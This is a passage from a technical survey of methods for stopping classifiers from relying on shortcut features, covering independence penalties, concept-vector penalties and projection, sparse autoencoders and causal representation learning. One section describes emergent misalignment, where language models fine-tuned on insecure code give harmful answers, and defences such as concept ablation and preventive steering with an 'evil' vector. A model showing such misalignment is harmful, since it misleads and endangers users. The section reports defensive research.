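The marginal penalty is the same for the perfect predictor as for one that uses only the shortcut. The last row shows the most accurate predictor with zero marginal penalty when scores must lie between 0 and 1. It lowers the score of positive examples with Z = 1 to 0.56 and raises that of negative examples with Z = 0 to 0.44, leaving the other positives at 1 and the other negatives at 0. With the label held fixed, changing Z now moves the score by 0.44. A strong marginal penalty can therefore teach a model to use an attribute it would otherwise have ignored.

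Veitch and colleagues saw something like this when they fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to tell from an Amazon review whether the product was tagged as clothing. This task is anti-causal, because the product determines what people write. Z was the star rating, as a stand-in for sentiment. They tested the models by swapping positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The marginal penalty made the predictions more sensitive to these swaps, and the conditional penalty made them less sensitive. On the helpfulness task, which is causal, the marginal penalty was the one that matched the diagram, and it reduced the sensitivity.

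In a more controlled test, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and made the suffix predictive of the review's score. After training with the conditional penalty, switching the suffix changed 1.4% of the predicted labels, compared with 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong enough marginal regularisation could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but accuracy on ordinary reviews then became very low.

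Matching the penalty to the diagram also helped when the link between label and sentiment changed. The label matched the sentiment in 30% of the training reviews. When this rose to 80% in the test, the unpenalised helpfulness model did worse than chance. Models with a small value of the appropriate MMD did better, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set.

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved that no single independence condition is right for every relation between attribute and label. They compared four conditions on photographs of toy objects in which the lighting depended on the object's category:

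| Predictions independent of lighting | Accuracy in a new environment |
|---|---|
| Over all examples | 72.7% |
| Within each environment | 76.2% |
| Within each label | 79.7% |
| Within each label and environment | 85.4% |

Conditioning on the environment matters here because each environment contained different toys, so the relevant features varied with the environment. On coloured digits, where the environments drew on the same digits, conditioning added less than a percentage point. Even the wrong conditions improved on ERM, which scored 65.5% on the toys. But Kaur and colleagues tuned every method on data like the test set, which let them detect when a penalty was too strong. With a larger λ, accuracy under a wrong condition fell below 40%.

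CACM takes a list of attributes and how each relates to the label, and gives each attribute its own penalty. On digits with both a colour shortcut and a change in rotation, it scored 54.1%, while the best of 15 other methods scored 49.3%. Guessing would score 50%, so CACM did only slightly better than chance. On Waterbirds with added weather effects, CACM raised worst-group accuracy to 70.5%, compared with 37.0% for ERM and 64.7% for the next best method.

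### Independence does not guarantee invariance

A model can pass the independence test and still depend on Z. Suppose a model answers "yes" for half the examples at each value of Z. It might ignore Z, or changing Z might reverse every answer, turning half from yes to no and half from no to yes. The observed proportions are the same in both cases. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use an example of this kind to prove that no set of independence conditions puts a lower limit on how often the answer would stay the same if Z changed.

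They also show that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that Z does not affect. If Z affects every input variable, the only invariant predictor is a constant. "Almost all" has its mathematical sense here, and the exceptions may include useful cases. In one of Fawkes and Evans's examples, Z adds 2 to a whole number, which doesn't change whether the number is odd or even. Photographs may be similar, since a colour cast changes every pixel but leaves the animal's outline recognisable.

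The exact cancellation in the yes-or-no example seems unlikely to arise by accident, and in Veitch and colleagues' experiments, models with a lower value of the right MMD were less sensitive to edits. Still, a low penalty can't replace a test on edited inputs. For text, such edits can even replace the penalty. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) proposes having a language model rewrite each input when the classifier is in use. In a biography, for instance, it would change the names and pronouns that express gender but not the description of the person's job. This avoids retraining, but the developer still has to know the shortcut and its possible values, and the rewriting has to leave everything else unchanged.

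### Reweighting the data before applying MMD

The conditional penalty splits the data by label as well as by attribute, so its estimates are noisy when some combinations are rare. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, avoid the split by first reweighting the data so that label and attribute are unrelated. Each example gets the weight

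u(y, z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

In the worked example, the weight is 0.25/0.45 ≈ 0.56 for the common combinations and 0.25/0.05 = 5 for the rare ones. After weighting, half the examples at each value of Z have label 1. The perfect predictor then has a mean score of 0.5 in both groups, so its marginal penalty is zero.

The method minimises the weighted task loss plus a weighted marginal MMD penalty on the representation. With unlimited data, the weights alone would be enough, because they stop the shortcut from predicting the label. With limited data, a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the loss, and the penalty makes the result depend less on them.

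If the MMD of the representation in the reweighted population is at most τ, changing the link between label and attribute can raise the risk by at most 2τ. This bound assumes that the label can be computed from the representation and that the class of functions in the MMD is large enough to contain the loss.

Makar and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They left out most of the women without pneumonia, so that 90% of the women in the training data had pneumonia, compared with 10% of the men. In the shifted test, half of each sex had it. These are average AUCs over five runs:

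| Method | Test data like the training data | Link with sex removed |
|---|---|---|
| ERM with weight decay | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| The same, reweighted | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| V-REx | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Marginal MMD, not reweighted | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Conditional MMD | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Marginal MMD, reweighted | 0.85 | 0.75 |

ERM did worse than its reweighted version even on data with the original link, and its scores varied a lot between runs, so it is a weak baseline. Compared with reweighting alone, which is a fairer baseline, the MMD penalty raised the score by 0.06 under the shift and barely lowered it without the shift. The conditional penalty is also correct for this diagram, but it did worse. Makar and colleagues think this is because small training batches contain too few examples of each combination.

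They also claim that the penalty makes better use of limited data, even when there is no shortcut to remove. For a linear model, let Δ be the difference between the average inputs at Z = 0 and Z = 1. Keeping the MMD below τ limits the model's weight along Δ to τ/‖Δ‖, so training has one direction fewer to fit. Let A be the largest allowed size of the weights, S the largest size of an input along Δ, and R its largest size in the remaining directions. The standard bounds on how much the model can overfit n examples are then

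with weight decay alone: A√(R² + S²) / √n

with an MMD of zero as well: A·R / √n

If S is three times R, as it might be when the background fills most of a picture, the second bound matches the first with a tenth as many examples. Both are upper limits for linear models, so the real reduction in examples may be much smaller.

The experiments partly support the claim. Makar and colleagues made their own bird pictures from gulls and warblers, and in one version paired birds and backgrounds at random. The MMD penalty still gave the best results, both on similar data and on test data that linked birds to backgrounds. But this experiment used only clear backgrounds, picked by hand. With the full set of backgrounds, where land was often hard to tell from water, no method was clearly best.

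### Attributes with many values

MMD compares two groups, so it suits a binary attribute such as sex but not a continuous one such as age. An attribute with several categories needs a separate MMD term for each pair. *DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) instead penalises *conditional distance correlation*, which handles continuous attributes, continuous labels and several attributes at once.

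For every pair of examples in a batch, the calculation finds the distance between their predictions and the distance between their attribute values. It subtracts row and column averages from both tables of distances, multiplies the tables entry by entry, and averages the result. In the full population, this average is zero only if predictions and attribute are independent. To condition on the label, the calculation repeats this for each example, giving more weight to others with similar labels, and rescales the results to lie between 0 and 1. A direct implementation needs memory proportional to the cube of the batch size, but Kavak and colleagues rearranged the algebra to reduce this to the square.

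They trained models on biased data and tested them on data without the bias. The scores are balanced accuracy (the average over classes) for the first two datasets and worst-group accuracy for MNLI, where the shortcut is the presence of negation words:

| Method | Waterbirds | FairFace (sex, with skin tone as shortcut) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.0% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| IRM, using groups as environments | 85.8% | 82.1% | 73.8% |
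| Conditional MMD | 85.3% | 82.4% | 62.7% |
| CIRCE, another conditional penalty | 89.4% | 82.2% | 51.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.5% | 84.0% | 75.5% |
| Distance correlation | 87.4% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| ERM on unbiased data | 90.8% | 90.4% | – |

Distance correlation beat group DRO by at most about a point, so there is little reason to prefer it for simple categories. It is more useful where group DRO does not apply, such as when both the label and the shortcut are continuous. On one such task, ERM explained 42% of the variance in the label, CIRCE 61% and distance correlation 69%. ERM on unbiased data explained 76%.

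The condition is harder to check when the label is continuous, because hardly any two examples share the same value. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) notes that testing conditional independence is impossible in general. It attributes the failures of kernel tests in practice to errors in estimating how a variable's distribution changes with the conditioning variable.

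All these methods also need some examples that break the pattern. If no waterbird in the dataset appears on land, the data cannot show which of the two features matters. The penalty also covers only labelled attributes. Kavak and colleagues trained a model to judge the size of shapes in pictures where both horizontal and vertical position were shortcuts. Penalising both almost eliminated reliance on position, while penalising only horizontal position reduced reliance on both, but some remained.

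### Penalising by estimated causal effect

Independence penalties treat an attribute as wholly irrelevant. Causal effect regularisation, the method of Kumar and colleagues, instead ties each attribute's influence to its estimated effect on the label. With T̂ₐ for the estimated effect of attribute a, the penalty is

Σₐ mean of [ (f(x) − f(x′)) − T̂ₐ ]²

where x′ is the same input with attribute a changed. This requires altered inputs. For tweets, Kumar and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite the parts that suggested the author's race.

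An error in the estimate becomes an error in the target. If the true effect is zero and the estimate is 0.15, the penalty is smallest when changing the attribute moves the prediction by 0.15. That is an improvement if ERM's prediction moves by 0.5, but would do harm if it moves by 0.05. Errors also grow when they matter most, because a stronger shortcut is harder to separate from a real cause. These are estimates from one of the two estimators that Kumar and colleagues tried, for attributes that should have no effect:

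| Dataset | No correlation (50% match) | 80% match | 99% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, all causes observed | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, one cause hidden | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Digits, with rotation as the shortcut | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, with the author's race as the shortcut | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

They prove that only the ranking of the effects has to be right, using a simpler penalty for linear models that multiplies the size of each attribute's weight by 1/|T̂ₐ|, where T̂ₐ is the attribute's estimated effect. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.4 for the relevant attribute and 0.1 for the shortcut. The multipliers are then 2.5 and 10, so the penalty falls mainly on the shortcut. If the shortcut's estimate were 0.7 instead, its multiplier would drop to 1.4 and the penalty would fall mainly on the relevant attribute.

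Causal effect regularisation relied less on the shortcut than ERM did on all three kinds of data, even with the hidden cause. This is better than an estimate of 0.70 would suggest, perhaps because ERM relied on the shortcut even more at that level of correlation. Accuracy was a poor guide to reliance on the shortcut. On the tweets, a method that first sorts attributes into spurious and causal had the best average accuracy across groups, but its predictions changed more with the author's race than ERM's did. Causal effect regularisation was about as accurate as ERM, and its predictions changed the least.

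Kumar and colleagues do not guarantee that the method works on anti-causal data, so the conditional and reweighted penalties have stronger theoretical support for anti-causal tasks such as diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays.

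## Penalising reliance on a direction inside the network

The attribute penalties above usually need the shortcut's value for every training example. A developer who has labelled only a few dozen examples can use them to find the direction in the network's activations that represents the shortcut, then penalise the model's sensitivity to that direction.

### Finding the direction

The vector a contains the activations that a chosen layer computes from an input. For image networks, researchers often choose the last convolutional layer, because later layers tend to represent more abstract concepts. Dreyer and colleagues leave open how to choose the best layer. Each example has a label t, which is 1 if the example contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't. A *concept activation vector* v should point from the activations of examples without the concept towards those of examples with it.

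The traditional method trains a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine (SVM), to predict t from a, and uses the classifier's weights as v. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that these weights can point well away from the concept's direction. Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first of two activations and nothing to the second, and both contain normally distributed noise with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The concept's direction is (1, 0), but the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). The classifier uses the second activation, which carries no information about the concept, to cancel some of the noise in the first.

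Their alternative uses the covariance between the activations and the label:

v ∝ Σ (a − ā)(t − t̄)

where ā and t̄ are averages over the labelled examples. With yes-or-no labels, this is proportional to the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, which gives (1, 0) in the example. Both methods need the same labels.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the two methods by adding a known artefact to images and recording how the activations of a VGG-16 network changed. The covariance-based vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, compared with less than 0.6 for the classifier-based ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

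A more accurate vector usually makes the penalty described below more effective. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-lesion dataset. When every test image had a timestamp, a ResNet-18 network scored 54% before correction, 59% after correction with an SVM's vector and 73% with the more accurate covariance-based vector. Accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 82% with the SVM's vector and to 76% with the covariance-based one. On hand X-rays with artificially raised brightness, a ResNet-18 scored higher with the SVM's vector (73% against 67%). Pahde and colleagues still recommend the classifier for detecting whether a concept is present.

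### The Right-Reason penalty

Dreyer and colleagues' method, RR-ClArC (Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation), fine-tunes a trained network with a penalty on its sensitivity to v. Write f(a) for the output that the remaining layers, the *head*, compute from the activations. If the activations move a small distance ε along v,

f(a + εv) − f(a) ≈ ε × (∇f(a) · v)

where ∇f(a) is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. The dot product is therefore the rate at which the output changes along the concept's direction. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally:

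penalty = (∇f(a) · v)²

Fine-tuning adds λ times the average of this penalty to the task loss.

Take a network with two activations. The first is 1 if the relevant feature is present and 0 if not, and the second does the same for the shortcut. Half the labelled images contain the shortcut. The relevant feature appears in seven-eighths of these but only one-eighth of the others, so the difference between the average activations is (0.75, 1). Scaled to length 1, this gives v = (0.6, 0.8). If the head is linear with weights w = (2, 1), its gradient is w for every input, and

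penalty = (2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8)² = 4

The shortcut's true direction is (0, 1), which would give a penalty of 1. More than half of the dot product, 1.2 out of 2, comes from the head's use of the relevant feature. This overlap between v and the relevant feature can misdirect training as well as inflate the penalty. With v = (0.6, 0.8), a head with weights (2, −1.5), which uses the shortcut in reverse, gets a penalty of zero, while the head we want, (2, 0), gets a penalty of 1.44.

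Balancing the concept examples can prevent this. If the labelled set contains equal numbers of all four combinations of relevant feature and shortcut, the relevant feature is equally common with and without the shortcut, so the difference between the averages is (0, 1).

For a network with several classes, the penalty applies to a weighted sum of the outputs:

penalty = (∇[m₁f₁(a) + … + mₖfₖ(a)] · v)²

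Let g₁, …, gₖ be the sensitivities of the individual outputs to v. If every weight m is 1, the penalty is (g₁ + … + gₖ)², so sensitivities of 1 and −1 cancel and the model can keep using the concept. Dreyer and colleagues got better results by setting each weight to 1 or −1 at random for every example. On average, the penalty is then g₁² + … + gₖ², which is zero only if no output depends on v.

To correct a single class, the developer sets its weight to 1 and the others to 0. Dreyer and colleagues planted timestamps in ImageNet photographs of tench, a fish, and applied the penalty only to that class. The network kept its accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", for which digits are a relevant feature. Accuracy on these classes fell with methods that changed the activations for every class.

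### Removing the direction by projection

The alternative is to remove the direction from the activations. *Projection* replaces a with

a′ = a − v (v · (a − a₀))

where a₀ is the average activation of examples without the concept and v has length 1. Every input then has the same component along v, so the head can't use it to tell inputs apart. This requires no retraining.

With a linear head, projecting the activations has the same effect as replacing w with w − (w · v)v, apart from a constant. The head (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which has zero penalty. An extremely strong penalty and a projection therefore restrict a linear head in the same way. At ordinary penalty strengths, the head can keep some sensitivity if removing it would raise the task loss too much, and it can learn to rely on other features instead during fine-tuning. A non-linear head can also satisfy the penalty on the training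 data and still respond to v on other inputs, which projection prevents.

Projection removes part of a relevant feature if v overlaps with it. In the example, the relevant feature's direction (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along v. Projection leaves (0.64, −0.48), which has a squared length of 0.64, so 36% of the squared length is lost. In general, the share lost is the squared cosine similarity between the feature's direction and v. Projection also leaves 36% of the squared length of the shortcut's direction, (0, 1).

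Projection can even make a good model use the shortcut. A head with weights (2, 0) ignores the shortcut, but after projection it behaves like (1.28, −0.96). Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen with classifier-based vectors even under very favourable conditions, where the concept's own features identify it perfectly and the task's features occupy separate activations. A classifier that maximises its *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples, will still give weight to task features if they help to separate those examples. Projecting out its direction then mixes the two kinds of feature. Some methods repeat the projection with new classifiers, which can eventually remove all the information in the representation. In experiments on text, repeated projection removed more of the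 task's features as the link between the concept and the task grew stronger, until the models were guessing.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, found the same problem in skin-lesion classifiers. They calculated vectors for band-aids, skin markers and light reflections. Clean images with pale skin or white patches also had large components along the reflection vector, and those features may matter for diagnosis. Projecting out all three vectors reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 83.3% to 61.0%, and EfficientNet-B0's from 85.3% to 51.5%. On synthetic birds with ten planted background objects, removing ten directions at once cut ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%.

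Bareeva and colleagues apply the projection only when a detector finds the artefact, when the network predicts a class linked to the artefact, or both. Requiring both conditions restored accuracy on clean skin images to 83.0% for ResNet-18 and 84.4% for EfficientNet-B0. But this version mostly protects images that needed no correction. When a reflection was pasted onto every test image, ResNet-18 scored 50.3% with it and 50.1% without correction. Using the predicted class alone as the trigger raised the score to 59.5%.

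### Separating entangled concepts

Pairs of images that differ only in the artefact give a more accurate vector than ordinary examples. For reflections, Bareeva and colleagues' covariance-based vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the true change in activations when computed from such pairs, compared with 0.47 when computed from ordinary dataset images. For a green box added to synthetic birds, the figures were 0.82 and 0.56. Some error remains because an added object can hide part of the bird.

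Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, instead correct the vectors after calculating them. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so their vectors point in similar directions. The method adjusts all the concept vectors together, penalising the squared cosine similarity between each pair. In the two-activation example, the shortcut's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the relevant feature's, calculated in the same way, is (0.8, 0.6). Rotating them apart equally until they are perpendicular gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), the correct directions.

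They tested this on a hair-colour classifier, with timestamps planted in 40% of the blonde images and 0.5% of the others. To entangle two artefacts, they also added a white box to half the images with timestamps and a tenth of those without. Projecting out the original timestamp vector helped a little when every test image had a timestamp, but it sharply reduced accuracy on clean images. With the adjusted vector, the classifier did well on both.

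This repair requires labels for the relevant concepts as well as the shortcut. Few datasets have as many labelled attributes as CelebA, which has 40. If the penalty on similarity is too strong, the vectors end up at right angles but no longer identify their concepts. A network also may not represent different concepts at right angles.

Penalties, like projections, can remove useful information. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, report that regularisation against shortcuts can also suppress causal features. A low penalty is therefore poor evidence that the model still uses the causal features.

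### Why the earlier layers stay frozen

A concept vector describes the activations of a particular network. If further training changes the layers that compute those activations, the concept can move to another direction. In the two-activation example, the earlier layers might learn to represent the shortcut along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v. A head with weights (0.8, −0.6) would then respond fully to the shortcut and incur no penalty. Projecting out the old v would not remove the shortcut either.

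Dreyer and colleagues therefore freeze the layer where they measured v and every layer before it, and fine-tune only the later layers. The head can then combine the existing features differently, but it can't use relevant features that the frozen layers never learned to compute. They suggest that a later round of training on clean data could update the whole network. Another option is to keep recalculating v as the network changes, which takes more computation and requires the labelled examples throughout training.

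### Single neurons and sparse autoencoders

The simplest direction to penalise is a single neuron, meaning one entry of the activation vector. In *Shortcut Mitigation via Spurious-Positive Samples*, Le, Schlötterer and colleagues (2026) first look for a small set of examples on which the model relies on the shortcut. They identify the neurons in an intermediate layer that matter most for those predictions, then regularise these neurons' influence. The method doesn't need shortcut labels or a separate dataset with balanced groups. *NeuronTune* (2025), which also needs no shortcut labels, looks for neurons whose high activations coincide with wrong predictions and suppresses their contribution. Lin and colleagues' two indistinguishable datasets show why such methods still have to assume something about shortcuts. *NeuronTune* assumes that they show up in the model's mistakes.

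Single neurons often represent more than one feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) examined a skin-lesion classifier and found that some neurons responded to coloured patches, some to lesions, and some to both. Suppressing a neuron that responds to both removes relevant information, as does projecting out an entangled vector.

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to split the activations into more specific features. It is a small network that converts the activation vector a into a longer vector h and then reconstructs a from h. Its training loss is

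reconstruction error + β × (sum of the absolute values in h)

The second term makes most entries of h zero for any given input, so each entry tends to respond to something narrower than a neuron does. Training the autoencoder takes many activations but no concept labels, which are needed only afterwards to find which entries correspond to the shortcut. The loss does not guarantee that an entry matches exactly one latent variable.

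Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used 25 to 200 labelled images from each of four groups to calculate the correlation between each entry of h and the presence of the shortcut. They then zeroed the 1% of entries with the highest correlations and passed the reconstructed activations to the original classifier. This method edits the activations without adding to the classifier's training loss, but the autoencoder's weights for an entry supply a direction that a penalty could use.

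They compared the method with retraining the last layer on balanced groups and with training on a subsample in which all groups are the same size. The worst-group accuracies with 25 and 200 labelled images per group were:

| Dataset and network | No correction | Sparse autoencoder (25 / 200) | Last layer retrained (25 / 200) | Balanced subsample (25 / 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% / 74.8% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 27.7% / 58.1% |
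| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% / 58.9% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 45.2% / 66.5% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% / 83.6% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 59.0% / 76.2% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% / 50.3% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 53.1% / 72.1% |

With ResNet-50, 25 labels per group were enough, and more hardly helped. With AlexNet, the autoencoder was the best method for skin lesions when labels were scarce but the worst with 200 labels. On Waterbirds, it was the worst regardless of the number of labels. This may mean the autoencoder separated the features less well in AlexNet, the older network.

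The method also worked with labels from a single class. With 25 benign skin-lesion images that had coloured bandages and 25 that didn't, ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.3%. One advantage of comparing images within a class is that the entries representing the class shouldn't correlate with the shortcut. Accuracy stayed roughly level until Ahsan and colleagues zeroed more than 70% of the entries, so the choice of 1% is not critical. This result also suggests that most entries contributed little to the classification.

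### Removing or adding a direction while a language model trains

*Concept ablation fine-tuning* applies projection during training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt and colleagues (2026) use interpretability tools to identify directions linked to unwanted concepts. They project these directions out of a language model's activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to lower its task loss without using them.

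The method was tested on three fine-tuning tasks. One involved *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablation reduced the misaligned responses by a factor of ten without worsening performance on the fine-tuning data.

The method requires no change to the training data and no examples from the setting where the model will be used. Because the direction can come from the model's activations on other text, the method can in principle work against a shortcut that holds in every training example, where invariance and attribute penalties fail. Someone still has to recognise which directions represent unwanted concepts. If fine-tuning also updates earlier layers, the model may come to represent the concept outside the ablated directions.

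*Preventive steering* does the opposite by adding the unwanted direction during training. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) calculated an "evil" vector by taking a model's average activations under instructions to be evil and subtracting its average activations under instructions to be helpful. They added a multiple of this vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning. Because the added vector already pushes the outputs towards the trait, the weights don't need to change as much in that direction. When the vector is removed after training, the trait should be weaker than it would have been without preventive steering.

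This was very effective against emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, and the responses stayed coherent. In reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards, the added vector could stop the model learning the task at all. It also made it harder to teach narrow behaviour that resembled the trait. Kaczér and colleagues tried penalising any departure from the original model's output probabilities. That also prevented emergent misalignment, but the model did poorly on an artificial arithmetic task that required answers very different from the original model's. They did not test concept ablation. The best method they tested overall mixed in ordinary training examples to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did, and it did not intervene on the activations.

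### Measuring entanglement in Llama and Gemma

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) studies whether the angle between two directions can predict when a shortcut will do harm. Singh used two language models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. At every layer, Singh trained one linear classifier to predict the task label and another to predict the shortcut. *Entanglement* is the absolute cosine similarity between the two classifiers' weight vectors.

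Two of the shortcuts were artificial features of film-review sentences. In one, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In the other, each sentence began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2", depending on its label. The third shortcut occurs naturally in MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The answer is more often yes when the sentences share many words.

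Singh varied the proportion of training examples that contained the shortcut. With capitals, Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 93.2% when no examples had the shortcut to 49.0%, no better than guessing, when 99% did. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The speaker labels reduced Gemma's accuracy less, and it still scored 84.2% when 99% of examples had the shortcut. On MNLI, with the shortcut in 99% of training examples, Llama scored 95.8% on test pairs that fitted the shortcut and 81.1% on a balanced set.

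The penalty discourages correlation between the activations' components along the label direction and the shortcut direction. Singh recalculated both directions every ten training steps, which avoids relying on an outdated vector. These are the accuracies without the shortcut, or on balanced data for word overlap, after training at 99%:

| Shortcut | Llama: ordinary / with penalty | Gemma: ordinary / with penalty |
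|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 69.6% / 79.6% | 61.2% / 71.2% |
| Word overlap | 80.2% / 90.2% | 81.3% / 91.3% |
| Speaker label | 86.0% / 85.8% | 88.2% / 88.0% |

Llama's 69.6% for capitals is higher than the earlier 49.0% because this comparison used 10,000 training examples instead of 2,000. The penalty helped with capitals and word overlap but not with speaker labels. But all four gains are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which is very unlikely across separate training runs. The main results also come from a single random seed, so the size of the benefit needs replication.

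Singh's explanation for the speaker labels is that the penalty had almost nothing to reduce, because their direction was already almost at right angles to the label direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.007 for Llama and 0.009 for Gemma. But Llama scored 14 points lower without the speaker labels, so it was clearly using them. Entanglement measures whether two directions overlap, and a model can use both even if they don't. In the two-activation example, the true directions of the relevant feature and the shortcut are at right angles, yet the head (2, 1) depends on both. The Right-Reason penalty with v = (0, 1) would detect the dependence on the shortcut, because it measures how much the output changes along the shortcut's direction.

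## Separating relevant from irrelevant latent variables

A concept vector describes the representation a network has learned, which may mix the shortcut with relevant features. *Causal representation learning* is meant to recover the latent variables themselves. Schölkopf and colleagues define it as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations, such as pixels. They note that most work on causality takes the variables as given.

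*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states the problem formally. A few latent variables S = (S₁, …, Sₙ) generate a much longer observation X = g(S), and different values of S always give different observations. For a picture of a cow, S might contain the animal's shape, the pasture and the lighting, while X contains every pixel. The learner sees only X and has to recover S and the causal relations among S₁, …, Sₙ.

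IRM aims only for a predictor that stays valid in new environments, and its representation can mix the relevant variables in any way that allows such a predictor. Causal representation learning has to separate the variables, for example to predict the effect of changing one of them. To avoid shortcuts, it is enough to find a block of activations that contains all the relevant variables and no others, even if the block mixes them.

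### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Latent variables are *identifiable* if the data determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as their order or units. Otherwise, two models can fit unlimited data perfectly and still infer different variables.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled data alone do not identify independent latent variables. The simplest case has two, say z₁ for shape and z₂ for background, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

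u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A generator that takes u₁ and u₂, undoes the rotation and then draws the picture produces exactly the same distribution of pictures, so no algorithm can determine from the pictures which pair is the real one.

The mistake matters if a developer then discards a variable. Suppose the label is "yes" whenever z₁ is positive. If the developer mistakes u₁ for the shape and discards u₂, the classifier will be right 75% of the time instead of 100%, and half the variance of its input will come from the background.

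Locatello and colleagues' theorem covers any independent variables with a probability density. This includes uniform variables, even though rotating them would change their distribution. Real data may have extra structure that a method can exploit, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice. But when they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets, random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They could not pick out the good models without labels, and they did not find that better-separated representations helped models learn later tasks from fewer examples.

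### What environments, interventions and pairs add

A second environment can rule out the rotation. Suppose the background's variance is 4 there, while the shape's is still 1. A combination of the two at angle θ has variance

cos²θ + 4 sin²θ

which equals 1 only if the background's share, sin θ, is zero. The variance of u₁ rises from 1 to 2.5. Among linear combinations of this size, then, only the shape has the same distribution in both environments.

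Paired views work similarly. If two photographs show the same cow on different pastures, a representation that takes the same value for both cannot depend on the pasture. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) proved that, under mild assumptions, pairs of samples taken before and after random, unknown interventions are enough to identify the variables and their causal structure. They confirmed this on simple images, including simulated robotic manipulation.

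Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, show that many such methods combine the same two constraints. The representation must preserve something that stays the same across parts of the data (*invariance*), and it must keep enough information (*sufficiency*). The methods differ mainly in what stays the same:

| Data | What stays the same |
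|---|---|
| Paired views | The values of the shared variables |
| Interventions on a variable | The distribution of the variables it does not affect |
| Time series | How the unaffected variables depend on the previous step |
| Several tasks | The variables that the tasks share |
| One task in several environments (IRM, V-REx) | The risk of the best predictor |

If the invariance and sufficiency constraints both hold, the representation contains all the information about the invariant variables and nothing else, though it may mix them with one another. This property is called *block-identifiability*. Yao and colleagues derive 30 existing results as special cases. In V-REx, the variance of the risks enforces invariance and the task loss enforces sufficiency, so it belongs to the same family as methods that recover latent variables.

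The theorem requires the invariance to fail as soon as the representation uses any other variable, which is a demanding condition. It does not hold when the sum of colour and texture is equally predictive in every training environment, which is why IRM can need more environments than there are shortcut dimensions. Invariant variables can also be irrelevant. If both photographs in every pair come from the same camera, the marks it leaves on them count as invariant.

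The theorem also leaves the changing variables unidentified. In the two-variable example, once the shape z₁ is known, either z₂ or z₂ + 3z₁ could serve as the second variable. Assuming that the second variable is independent of z₁ removes this ambiguity. Developers can ignore the ambiguity if they only want to discard the background, but they need to resolve it to know what the shortcut was.

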